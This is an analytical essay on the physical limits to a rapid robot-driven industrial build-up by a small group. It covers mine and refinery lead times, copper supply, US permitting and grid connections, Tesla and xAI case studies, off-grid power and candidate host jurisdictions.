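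Oil is the exception. Binder estimates that building an economy five times as large with today's methods would take at least 2,500 billion barrels, and only about 1,500 billion remain. But a small group would use too little oil or metal to deplete the world's deposits, so it has more reason to worry about delivery dates.

### Why a mine takes 16 years

*Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026), by the data company S&P Global, gives an average of 17.5 years from the discovery of a copper deposit to production. Manalo's *From Discovery to Delay* (2026) covers 232 mines across all metals and gives an average of 16 years. The 203 mines already operating took 14 years on average, and the other 29 are on course to take nearly 30.

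Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan (2024), in *Mine development times*, divide the time into stages, using an earlier sample of 127 mines that did open:

| Stage | All 127 mines | The 34 copper mines |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration and studies | 11.9 years | 12.4 years |
| Decision to build, including finance | 1.5 years | 1.4 years |
| Construction to start-up | 2.3 years | 2.4 years |

Permits have no row of their own because companies apply for them throughout. *Permitting Timelines*, from the American mining society SME, explains that a company needs new permits before each phase, so the waits add up. On US federal land, the government expects the environmental impact statement to take about four years, according to Bonakdarpour and colleagues. Work on the statement starts only after officials have accepted the company's plans as complete, and getting that acceptance often takes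 years too.

Manalo found that permits are also the main reason mines due to open from 2026 onwards are running late. Prospectors discovered Arizona's Resolution copper deposit in 1995, and it may not produce anything until the mid-2030s. The mine cleared its main federal hurdle in March 2026 but still needs state permits for water, air and waste. Ecuador's government revoked the Loma Larga gold mine's environmental licence because of local protests, four months after granting it.

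These averages include many years when nobody was working on the mine. Manalo (2024) describes a Russian copper mine, Bystrinskoye, that took 32 years to open, partly because its owners had trouble securing funds. The fastest mine in S&P Global's sample of 127 took six years. A group with money wouldn't have to find a deposit either. S&P Global counts 263 major copper deposits discovered since 1990, of which 165 have never produced anything. Of those 165, 135 still lack a finished feasibility study and 17 are under construction or close to opening. That leaves about 13 with finished studies and no construction, though most of them have probably stalled for a reason.

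AI and robots could shorten much of the work. A group could drill hundreds of exploration holes at once, have AI design the mine while the samples came in, and build around the clock. A group with cash could skip the search for finance. The economists Vespignani and Smyth (2024) argue that AI could also make finance cheaper for everyone, since investors demand a higher return when a project takes a long time to pay off. That is plausible if AI does shorten the projects.

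Other steps are hard to speed up. Acid can take months to seep through a test column of ore, and a study of a river's normal flow must cover at least a full year. Resolution's ore lies a kilometre down, and only a few machines fit at the bottom of a shaft. Public consultations and court cases take as long as the law allows.

Suppose exploration and studies took two years instead of 12.4, the group paid cash, and robots halved the building time to 1.2 years. The mine would open after 3.2 years, or 7.2 if the host country required a four-year environmental review. A factory that doubles every year grows ninefold in 3.2 years and nearly 150-fold in 7.2, so the group would have to start a mine far larger than its current factory could use and pay for it out of that factory's output.

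### Refineries and who owns them

Factories can't use ore until it is refined, and a few countries do most of the refining. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) puts the leading country's share of refining at an average of 70% across the main energy minerals. That country is Indonesia for nickel and China for most of the others. According to Flanagan's figures, China mined less than 8% of the world's copper in 2025 but did almost half of the world's copper refining.

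For copper, this concentration is less of an obstacle than it looks. Smelters outside China ran at less than 70% of capacity in 2025, according to the IEA. They have half of the world's copper smelting capacity, so more than 15% of the total stood idle. Smelters are so short of ore that the standard fee for processing it fell to zero in 2026. A group that owned ore could easily find someone to smelt it.

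The rarer materials are harder to get. In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven heavy rare earths, and some carmakers outside China had to cut or pause production, even though rare earths account for less than 1% of a car's value. This weakens any argument from mining's 1% share of output, because a small share means buyers can afford a higher price, which doesn't help if the supplier refuses to sell. The IEA also found that a refinery outside the leading country costs 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Only one or two companies make the equipment for refining the purest gallium, which some chips require.

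The Manyar copper smelter in Indonesia, a $3.7 billion plant owned by Freeport, shows how long a refinery can take. Indonesia Miner's *Freeport Smelter to Resume Operations in Third Quarter of 2026* dates the start of construction to October 2021 and the official opening to June 2024. Work stopped that October after a fire in the plant that makes sulphuric acid from the smelter's fumes. Reuters' *Freeport Indonesia says Manyar smelter resumes operations after fire* (2025) reported a restart in May 2025, with full output expected by December. In September 2025, a mud flow shut the Grasberg mine, which supplies the ore, and Freeport had to cut back the smelter's operations again. The company planned another restart for September 2026 and full capacity by the end of 2027, according to Indonesia Miner's *Freeport’s Manyar Smelter to Resume Operations in September 2026*.

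If that plan holds, Manyar will have taken just over six years to go from the start of construction to full capacity. Construction took 32 months, including pandemic delays, and repairs, waiting for ore and gradual start-up account for the other three and a half years. Robot builders could shorten only the construction. Tesla was quicker with a lithium refinery in Texas. It broke ground in May 2023 (Tesla, 2023), and the site manager quoted by EVMagz said that the whole plant was starting up in 2025. Even two years is long enough for two doublings if each takes one year.

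### How far bought metal would go

A group could delay needing its own mine by buying refined metal. Suppose its seed weighs 1,000 tonnes and doubles every year, and copper makes up 5% of the weight of its equipment, including cables and transformers. The 5% is a guess. If the true share were 10%, the group would reach each level of copper demand one year sooner.

| Doubling | Copper needed for it | Total since the start | Share of world refined output in 2025 |
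|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 800 tonnes | 1,550 tonnes | 0.003% |
| 10th | 25,600 tonnes | 51,150 tonnes | 0.09% |
| 14th | 410,000 tonnes | 819,000 tonnes | 1.4% |
| 17th | 3.3 million tonnes | 6.6 million tonnes | 11% |
| 20th | 26 million tonnes | 52 million tonnes | 90% |

At the end of July 2026, the warehouses of the main metal exchanges held 964,095 tonnes of copper, the most since 2003, according to Metal Radar's *Global copper market in 98kt surplus in H126* (2026). That is enough for 14 doublings, and ten would use just over a twentieth of it. At July's price of about $13,500 a tonne, the copper for ten doublings would cost $690 million, but the copper for the first five would cost only $21 million. The group could therefore buy copper as it grew instead of stockpiling it all in advance.

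The group would probably start to have trouble buying enough copper at about the 16th doubling, which needs 1.6 million tonnes. *Acid test* reports that accidents and other disruptions took 1.5 million tonnes off the world market in 2025, enough to turn a surplus of refined copper into a shortage. At one doubling a year, the group would reach this point after about 16 years. A mine begun on the first day could be open by then, even at today's average pace. If the group doubled every four months, it would reach this point in just over five years and would have to buy a working mine or one that was nearly finished.

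Mine lead times are a much more immediate problem for a whole economy, which already uses almost all the copper that refineries make. Exchange stocks equal only 12 days of world output. Lead times are also a much more immediate problem for a group that starts very large, like the company in Forethought's scenario that doubles $1 trillion of physical capital every month. If the world's 800 million tonnes of copper are spread evenly over roughly $400 trillion of capital, the company's first doubling needs 2 million tonnes and its second needs 4 million. The world's refineries make about 2.4 million tonnes a month, so by its second month the company would have to strip copper out of existing equipment or switch to aluminium.

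### Scrap, poor ore and common rock

Scrap is a large source of copper that needs no mine. *Recycled copper output climbs as market shows surplus* (Snowden, 2026) reports that refiners worldwide made 445,000 tonnes of copper from scrap in January 2026. Much of the supply already has buyers, though. Flanagan estimates that Americans recovered 760,000 tonnes from factory offcuts in 2025 but only 160,000 tonnes from discarded products. The tenth doubling would take 16% of the copper from discarded products. The supply of scrap also grows slowly because copper stays in use for decades, and the group's own new machines would yield little scrap for years.

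A group might instead work a local deposit too poor to interest a mining company. With ore of 0.2% copper and 80% recovery, each tonne of metal takes 625 tonnes of ore. For the fifth doubling, the group would need half a million tonnes of ore to produce copper it could buy for $11 million. For the tenth, it would need 16 million tonnes and a large open pit. Leaching the ore with acid would avoid the need for a smelter, and this process already produces over 15% of newly mined copper. But the group would depend on sulphuric acid. After war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and China banned acid exports, some copper producers had only 30 to 60 days' supply of sulphur or acid left.

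Ordinary rock is about 0.006% copper, or one tonne in 17,000. Below a grade of roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms grains that a mill can separate. The copper atoms sit inside other minerals, and a refiner has to break down the rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium are common enough that a group could get them from ordinary rock or clay, though this would take a lot of power. A group that wanted to use only materials from its own site would therefore have to wind its motors with aluminium. Replacing the copper needed for the tenth doubling would take about 12,800 tonnes of aluminium, and smelting that much in a year would need a steady 22 megawatts.

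## Adding permits, zoning and grid connections

A group that has bought all its metal in advance still needs a legal site for its machines and enough power to run them. Binder's faster estimates assume no delay for permits, but a real factory has to wait for them. In the United States, a large factory on undeveloped land takes roughly four years to go from choosing a site to full output. Permits take about one of those years if the group applies for them all at once. For a self-replicating factory, whether that wait comes once or with every doubling matters more than how long it is.

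### From bare land to full output

The group first needs to buy a site or pay for an option to buy it later. It then has to comply with local zoning rules, which list the uses allowed in each zone. A factory in an industrial zone usually needs only a site plan and building permits, but on farmland the council must first hold public hearings and vote to rezone.

Federal environmental review applies only if a federal agency has a decision to make, such as whether to let the group fill a wetland or build on federal land. According to CATF's *NEPA insights* (2026), the simplest reviews take days or weeks. The law limits an environmental assessment to one year and a full environmental impact statement to two years, or three in extraordinarily complex cases. About 99% of reviews take one of the two shorter routes, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact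 Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). Impact statements finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years, down from 3.6 in 2019.

Critics of the system often quote a longer figure. A speaker in Carbon Capture Coalition's *House Natural Resources Hearing on Permitting Purgatory* (2025) gives an average of four and a half years. That matches CEQ's mean for 2010 to 2018, which a few very slow cases pulled up. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours regulation, concludes that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay. This is probably right for most factories on private land, because they need no impact statement. Lawsuits should also cause less delay after the Supreme Court's 2025 *Seven County* decision, which told judges to defer to agencies on these reviews.

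Air permits affect more factories. A new plant that could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant needs a federal Clean Air Act permit before construction. For steel mills, copper smelters and some other listed industries, the threshold is 100 tons. Officials have a year to decide once an application is complete, but VandenMeiracker (2026), writing for an engineering consultancy, describes delays of months and sometimes years. An assembly plant may stay under the threshold and need only a simpler state permit. A group that wants full closure would need its own steel mill and chemical plants, so it would face the slowest permits.

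Existing rules forbid builders to lay foundations or underground pipes for polluting equipment before they have an air permit, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026) explains. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidance that could let builders grade land, pour some concrete pads and dig utility trenches before the permit arrives, according to Power Magazine's *EPA Streamlines Preconstruction Permitting to Accelerate Power Plants*. In May 2026 EPA proposed adding this permission to its regulations for any part of a plant that emits nothing. On a site that is already zoned, the change could let builders do months of work while they wait for the permit.

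Water reviews now have a firmer deadline too. If a project needs a federal permit and will discharge into protected waters, the state must certify that it meets water-quality rules. Congress gave states a year to do this, but some restarted that period by asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests. EPA (2026) banned that practice in a final rule on 2 December.

Getting a grid connection may take the longest. The grid operator has to study whether its lines can carry the new load, and the utility then builds whatever is missing. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found that PJM's rules appeared unjust because they lacked clear procedures for large new customers. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding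 Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) suggests counting a new customer as large from 50 megawatts. A factory that starts at 5 megawatts, and whose demand doubles each time its machinery does, would pass that threshold in its fourth doubling.

The new rules are still unsettled. The regulator, FERC, sent separate orders to the grid operators instead of writing one national rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In October it rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off large customers that had no matching new power plants (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). PJM then proposed studying large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

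Even if a study took only one year, power would take longer to arrive. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, said that connecting a data centre of more than 100 megawatts could take up to seven years. According to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026), the IEA's World Energy Outlook lists grid connections among the main limits on data-centre growth and finds that planned projects in Texas and northern Virginia far exceed what the grids there can now support.

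The example below is a large factory on private farmland with a wetland, an air permit and a new grid connection.

| Step | Starts in month | Takes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site control | 0 | 3 months | Assumed |
| Rezoning | 3 | 9 months | Assumed, with no organised opposition |
| Environmental assessment | 3 | 12 months | Legal limit |
| Air permit | 3 | 12 months | Legal limit for a complete application |
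| Water certification | 3 | 12 months | Legal limit |
| Grid study | 3 | 12 months | PJM's proposal |
| New power lines and transformers | 15 | 24 months | Assumed |
| Construction and equipment | 15 | 24 months | Low end for Western countries |
| Ramp-up to full output | 39 | 6 months | Assumed |

The factory reaches full output after 45 months. Adding up every row gives nine and a half years, which is too long because some steps overlap. A typical full impact statement takes 29 months, including the final decision. If the project needed one, the factory would reach full output after just over five years. If the new power lines took five years instead of two, the finished factory would have no grid power for three years.

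### What Tesla saved in Shanghai

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 working days, or about eight months. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* counts those days from the permits to the power connection. Tesla signed its agreement with the city in July 2018, broke ground in January 2019 and was making trial cars by October, 15 months after the agreement.

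Tesla waited even longer to start building its second Shanghai factory, which makes large batteries. It signed the contract in April 2023, according to Gabriella's *Shanghai grants approval for Tesla's Megapack factory in Lingang New Area*, and 13 months passed before the city approved the construction plan. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla expands into China's grid market* (2025) reports that construction took seven months, from May to December 2024, and that the first battery came off the line the following February. The whole project took 22 months. Officials may not have caused all of the 13-month wait, since Tesla started using the city's new approvals service only in December 2023, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024).

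Some of the car factory's speed came from Chinese law. The city took the land by compulsory purchase, gave objectors six days to respond, and scheduled ten working days for the public environmental consultation. State help also saved time. State-owned banks lent quickly, the state grid company ran a power line to the site, and Fortune's *How Elon Musk Built a Tesla Factory in China* (2020) mentions concessions on approvals. Tesla's engineers saved more time by using crews on several shifts and building a simpler plant, which at first assembled many parts from the United States.

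A small group could copy only the engineering. Tesla's other factories give a rough idea of how much that would achieve, since the same company built them. Its Texas plant took about 17 months from the start of construction to limited production, nearly twice as long as Shanghai, though the building is also much larger. The Texas site is outside any city, and counties in Texas have little power over zoning. Denain and Rivière give general figures of 6 to 9 months for a fast project in China, 10 to 12 months for an ordinary one there, and two years or more in most Western countries. In Texas, a rich company beat the Western figure, but not by enough to match China's.

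### Reusing an existing plant

A group in the West could save the most time by buying an existing factory. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American car plant for new products takes 6 to 10 months. Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville needed 8 to 10 months to switch from petrol to electric vehicles. With another three months for the purchase and six for ramp-up, a group could reach full output in 15 to 19 months instead of 45. An old car plant comes with industrial zoning, roads and a large power connection. It may also have a usable air permit, though adding furnaces could require a new one.

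A plant that size would give the group enough room to assemble robots for a long time. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory could make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, so 3 million square feet could produce 270,000 a year. That is enough for the ninth doubling of a group that started with 1,000 humanoids. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on the production target of a factory that so far makes at most 500 a year. The group would also need other sites for metals, chemicals and power equipment, and restarting a disused steelworks is harder than refitting an empty assembly hall.

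### Local opposition and the new Congress

The federal reforms do not affect zoning, which gives local opponents their best chance to stop a project. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American data-centre projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. A robot factory could face the same complaints about noise, water and electricity bills. It would also employ few people, so it could not promise the jobs that often win over a council.

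Candidates of both parties campaigned on these electricity bills before the November 2026 elections, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could push for stricter conditions on large power users, but any new law would need President Trump's signature. State and local elections may affect a factory's opening date more, because councils decide zoning and states regulate the utilities that serve the factory.

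### One approval or one for every generation

Suppose a factory can double every year, but a new site needs two years of approvals before building starts. The time to five doublings depends on how often the group has to wait:

| Approvals | Time to five doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 5 years |
| Once, for a site where the factory can keep expanding | 7 years |
| For each generation, while the factory keeps making machines and stores them | 10 years |
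| For each generation, and the factory makes new machines only after approval | 15 years |

In the third case, the two-year wait acts as a construction lag and lengthens the doubling time from one year to two. The gap between the second and fourth cases keeps growing. After 15 years, the group with one approved site would have 8,192 times its original machinery, compared with 32 times for the group that stopped for each approval.

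A group could get the seven-year result on several sites if it always applied two years ahead. But each time it would have to request room for four times as much machinery as it owned, and pay for land long before it could use it.

Expanding on one site has limits too. A 100,000-square-foot factory would need 3.2 million square feet after five doublings, about the size of Ford's Louisville plant. After ten doublings it would need 102 million square feet, or 2,350 acres on one level, which is more than Tesla's entire 2,100-acre site in Texas. An air permit limits what a plant can emit and a grid agreement limits how much power it can draw, so permission for a machine shop would not legally allow the group to run a steelworks there. To expand under its first approvals, the group would have to tell officials at the start how large it planned to become.

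### Whether a group could ignore permits

Building before the final permit arrives is sometimes legal. Tesla built its factory near Berlin on preliminary approvals, according to The B1M's *How Tesla Builds Its Factories So Quickly*. If officials had refused the final permits, Tesla would have had to remove the buildings. After environmentalists objected, Tesla redesigned the foundations and cut the number of concrete piles from 15,000 to about 500. The B1M expected the final permits by the end of 2020, but they did not come until March 2022. The arrangement saved time, but only because the authorities knew about the project and supported it.

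Fines alone would not stop a group from building illegally. The maximum civil penalty under the Clean Air Act is a little over $120,000 a day for each violation, or about $44 million a year. If a $1 billion factory can double in a year, a year's delay means losing $1 billion of new machinery. Officials can also be slow to act. xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis for about a year before the county issued a permit.

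Orders to stop work are a greater threat. In 2004 the Supreme Court upheld EPA orders that prevented a mining company in Alaska from building a generator, even though the state had issued a permit for it. A local building inspector can also halt construction within days, and utilities usually won't connect a building until it passes an electrical inspection. A group might get away with unpermitted work inside an existing workshop for a doubling or two, but officials could easily spot an unpermitted steel mill and shut it down.

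## Powering the factories without the grid

A group that cannot wait years for a grid connection has to generate its own electricity, called off-grid power. Every mine, furnace and machine tool depends on it, and Binder found that the energy industries take longer than any others to make back what went into building them.

### How energy payback limits growth

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all that energy goes into making more panels, the stock can grow by only a tenth a day. In general,

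g ≤ 1/T

where g is the growth rate and T the payback time. A ten-day payback therefore rules out doubling in less than about seven days. A short payback time does not guarantee fast growth, but a long one rules it out.

Binder used the input-output tables to calculate a payback time for each industry, counting everything its suppliers use. He then repeated the calculation for an economy that runs entirely on electricity from today's large solar farms.

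| Industry | Payback time now | Payback time with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |

With solar power, electricity generation alone limits growth to 0.64 a year. Including every other industry lowers the maximum to 0.48 a year, compared with 1.15 for the present mix of fuels. Ignoring construction delays, the doubling time is 17 months with solar and 7 months with the present mix. Solar is slower because nearly all of its cost comes before it produces anything, whereas a gas plant is cheap to build and uses fuel only as it runs. Even if energy were free, the maximum would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

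### A solar farm that lasts one year

Most of the material in today's solar panels is there to help them survive 25 years outdoors. A factory that doubles every few months does not need panels that last that long, so Binder designed a system to last one year.

The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel. Robots would roll it out on the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so well that half a micrometre is thick enough. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one near-infrared, which makes it a tandem cell. In a sunny place, sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. With 25% efficiency and a fifth of the output lost to dust, heat and wiring, the film delivers 40 watts per square metre. Making it takes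 4.08 megajoules per square metre, which the film generates in 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours.

Copper cables carry the current to the middle of each hectare, where a converter raises the voltage for aluminium lines on steel towers. The payback time of the whole system is 1.7 days if the factories are next to the panels, but the extra wiring raises it to 12.3 days if they are 1,000 km away.

Binder chose iron-air batteries to supply power at night. They turn iron ore into iron as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. They return about 55% of the energy put into them, but the ore costs almost nothing. With a 1,000 km power line, adding the batteries shortens the payback time to 10.4 days, because a line that carries steady power needs less than half as much aluminium as one sized for the midday peak.

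The factories that make all this take energy to build too. The faster they multiply, the younger the average factory is, and the less output it has had to spread that energy over. The payback time becomes T = T₀ + gC, where T₀ is the payback time if factories were free and C measures the energy tied up in them. At the maximum growth rate g = 1/T, so

Cg² + T₀g = 1

For the system with the 1,000 km line and batteries, T₀ is 10.4 days and C is 154 days squared. That gives a growth rate g of 0.054 a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Binder raises this to 16 days to allow for the time to process materials and build the factories. The four versions, with and without the long line and the batteries, double in 9 to 23 days.

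These figures depend on technology that nobody can buy. They assume that factories can make perovskite tandem cells at scale and that the cells last a year outdoors. The battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also assumes abundant robot labour, factories built close together with almost no delays between them, and decades of engineering advances. The AI model Claude helped with the design and sized the factories. The result doesn't depend much on that sizing, since the 13 days becomes 32 if the factories are as expensive as today's.

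Even if it all worked, only the power supply would double in weeks. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might limit growth more than power would. The panels' short life is also a risk for a small group, because if an embargo or a lawsuit stopped its panel factory for a year, it would lose its whole power supply.

### What xAI built in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides the best evidence of how fast a company can power itself with equipment already on the market. According to a legal notice from the environmental law group Earthjustice, xAI announced a huge data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, now called Colossus 1, in June 2024. The local utility could supply only a small part of the power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. By April 2025, campaigners had counted 35 turbines, with a capacity of about 420 megawatts. That July, the county permitted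 15 turbines, with a capacity of 247 megawatts.

xAI put the power plant for its next data centre, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. On 29 July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines needed no air permit if they stayed on their trailers and each left within 12 months. The first turbines arrived three days later. The totals below come from the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which lists every unit with its capacity and arrival date.

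| Arrival dates | Turbines added | Capacity added | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 29 August 2025 | 18 | 405 MW | 405 MW |
| 30 November 2025 to 6 January 2026 | 9 | 170 MW | 576 MW |
| 24 March to 15 July 2026 | 42 | 1,200 MW | 1,776 MW |

xAI gave the state no advance notice of the later arrivals, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026). When the count reached 46 in May, the regulator said the company did not have to.

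The permanent plant has gone more slowly. In March 2026, after about seven months, the state issued a permit for 41 turbines that will generate 1.2 gigawatts. Supply problems then delayed some of them. To cover the gap, the state let 13 temporary turbines run past their 12-month limit, until the end of 2026, in an order dated 30 July. In return, xAI agreed to add no more temporary turbines and to retire all 69 on a schedule. *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (Hardiman, 2026) reported the first 11 removals at the end of August. The schedule allows the other 58 to stay until at least mid-December, and the company told the Memphis Flyer (2026) that the last will be removed by July 2027.

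The order also declared that the temporary turbines had broken no state permit rule. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, disagrees and sued under the federal Clean Air Act in April 2026. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, the suit covers 27 turbines that could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. This is nearly seven times the usual threshold for a federal permit. The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines and impose civil penalties. If a judge counted every turbine as a separate violation and imposed the maximum penalty for a year, xAI would owe $1.2 billion, though courts rarely impose that much.

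The US Justice Department took xAI's side. On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the case but could not end it, according to Moltzen (2026) in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. Four days later, the department filed a claim asking her to declare that it could end the case. In the claim, it quoted a Defense Department official who called the continued operation of Grok, xAI's chatbot, "a matter of paramount national security". Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that on 30 October Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the suit and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources". In late October, the NAACP's request for an order to halt the turbines while the case proceeds was still pending.

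The NAACP brought the first appeal against the permanent plant's permit, arguing that the Memphis area already fails federal smog standards and that the state should have required matching emissions cuts elsewhere. The state's permit board upheld the permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). xAI may also have to pay up to $6.1 million in fines over alleged water permit violations (*SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026).

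The case shows that a rich company can get power faster than even a yearly doubling requires. xAI installed 405 megawatts in a month and more than quadrupled that within a year. But it did so openly, with a regulator that chose not to require permits and a federal government that went to court to keep the turbines running. A group without such support would have been much less likely to keep 69 unpermitted turbines running for long.

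### What a group could order instead

Trailer-mounted turbines are quick to install because they are already built, so the supply is limited. New turbines are also scarce. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts and planned to make about 20 gigawatts a year. A new customer would wait about four years for a turbine and then still have to build the plant.

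The next table gives rough estimates for a site that needs a steady 3.2 gigawatts. They are based on recent American prices and on the Southaven site, where the 41 permanent turbines stand on 114 acres.

| Source | Time until it runs | Cost per steady kilowatt | Land | Gas per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer-mounted turbines | Weeks, if any are available | $1,200 | 300 acres | 700 million cubic feet |
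| Large gas plant with steam recovery | 5 years or more | $2,500 | 300 acres | 500 million cubic feet |
| Gas engines | 1.5 to 3 years | $1,800 | 300 acres | 600 million cubic feet |
| Fuel cells | Several months | $3,500 | Under 300 acres | 500 million cubic feet |
| Solar panels with batteries | 1 to 2 years | $7,000 | 80,000 acres | None |

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it. In 2025 the manufacturer Bloom Energy supplied the software company Oracle with a working system in 55 days. But Bloom expected to have the capacity to make only about 2 gigawatts of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, so a group that wanted a gigawatt or more would be competing for a large share of its output.

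Gas engines suit a group that eventually wants to make its own power equipment, because they are piston engines, which a foundry and a good machine shop can make. Large turbines need heat-resistant blades that only a handful of companies can cast.

Fast growth makes solar power much less attractive than gas. If gas is $4 per thousand cubic feet, fuel for a trailer-mounted turbine costs about $320 a year per kilowatt. An ordinary utility that could earn 7% on its money elsewhere would pay about $405 a year per kilowatt for the turbine and its fuel, and only slightly more, $490, for solar with batteries. A group that could double its money every year gives up growth at a continuous rate of 69% a year on whatever it spends, so the turbine costs it about $1,150 a year per kilowatt and solar about $4,850. A group trying to grow quickly would probably start with gas and accept its dependence on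 the supplier.

### From 100 megawatts to 3.2 gigawatts

A site that starts with 100 megawatts and doubles its demand every year needs 3,200 megawatts after five years. It has to add half of that in the fifth year, and those 1,600 megawatts are nearly as much as all 69 of xAI's temporary turbines could supply. The ninth doubling would add 25,600 megawatts, more turbine capacity than GE Vernova planned to make in a year.

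Simple turbines generating the first 100 megawatts would burn about 22 million cubic feet of gas a day, which trucks could deliver as liquefied gas in about 27 loads. At 3.2 gigawatts, the site would need 700 million cubic feet a day, or about 850 truckloads. That is nearly 1% of US gas consumption. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that the permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. That implies burning about 270 million cubic feet of gas a day, which scales to 720 million at 3.2 gigawatts, close to the estimate here.

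The site would therefore need a large pipeline, and the pipeline company could cut off its power by closing a valve. One of the largest tanks for liquefied gas would supply the site for only about five days. Neighbours would also notice the plant. Homes stand half a mile from xAI's turbines in Southaven, and residents have filed a class action over the constant noise, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Drone images in Simon's *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (2026) also showed which turbines were running.

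If the group used solar panels and batteries, no supplier could switch off the power it already had. But today's panels take up about 25 acres for each megawatt of steady power, so the site would need 2,500 acres at the start and 80,000 after five years. That is 125 square miles, more than five times the area of Manhattan. Anyone could see it in the free satellite images that cover most land every few days. The area allows for battery losses but not for dark winter weeks. To get through those, the group would have to add perhaps 40% more panels, use some gas engines or slow the factory down. Binder's film would take about 27,000 acres, still far too much to hide.

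An embargo on solar equipment would stop the site from growing but would not shut it down. The fifth doubling would use about 1% of the solar panels the world installs in a year and perhaps 8% of the grid batteries, so batteries would probably run short first.

A group could avoid the pipeline company by building beside a gas field and drilling its own wells. A good new shale well can produce 15 million cubic feet a day, so two would be enough for the first 100 megawatts. For 3.2 gigawatts, the group would need nearly 50, and it would have to keep drilling because a well's output usually falls by more than half in the first year. It would also need drilling rights and permits, so it would depend on the government that grants them instead of on a gas supplier.

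## Asking which governments would host the build-up

A group facing years of permits at home could move to a country or town whose government would allow the factories. Binder argues that such a place will always exist, because investors could build an automated economy almost anywhere and the profits would be enormous. If one American state bans the robots, a neighbouring state gets the factories and the money. If the United States bans them and China does not, China soon has a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. Those countries would remain tempted, since any that gave in would be much richer within a few years. In a Forethought podcast, Binder and Moorhouse discuss why this competition makes restraint unstable.

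This is a good argument that some country would allow an industrial explosion, although "almost anywhere" is too broad because few countries control advanced chips and AI. It is a much weaker argument that a small group could outbuild a state. Binder also points out that a state with few people but automated industry could field more firepower than a far more populous state without it. A government that understood this would have a strong reason to want the factories for itself.

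Small hosts have little to contribute besides land and laws. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* models investors diverting part of America's yearly output into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they divert 13%, about the share the country now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve years. But 0.1% of American output is roughly $30 billion a year, most of what Honduras produces. A group in a country with an economy that size would have to import nearly all its machinery.

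### What four hosts offer

The four hosts below differ mainly in how much they can provide beyond permission to build.

| Host | Can waive or provide | Cannot supply | Wants in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company town (Starbase, Texas) | Zoning, building permits, city property tax | State and federal permits | Investment and jobs |
| Chartered private zone (Próspera, Honduras) | Its own taxes, customs, labour rules and courts | A secure legal basis, military protection | A share of tax revenue, jobs |
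| Wealthy state (Abu Dhabi) | Land, power, capital, quick approvals | Advanced chips without American consent | Part ownership, computing power |
| State arms zone (Alabuga, Russia) | Taxes, customs duties, workers, air defence | Many of the parts | Weapons |

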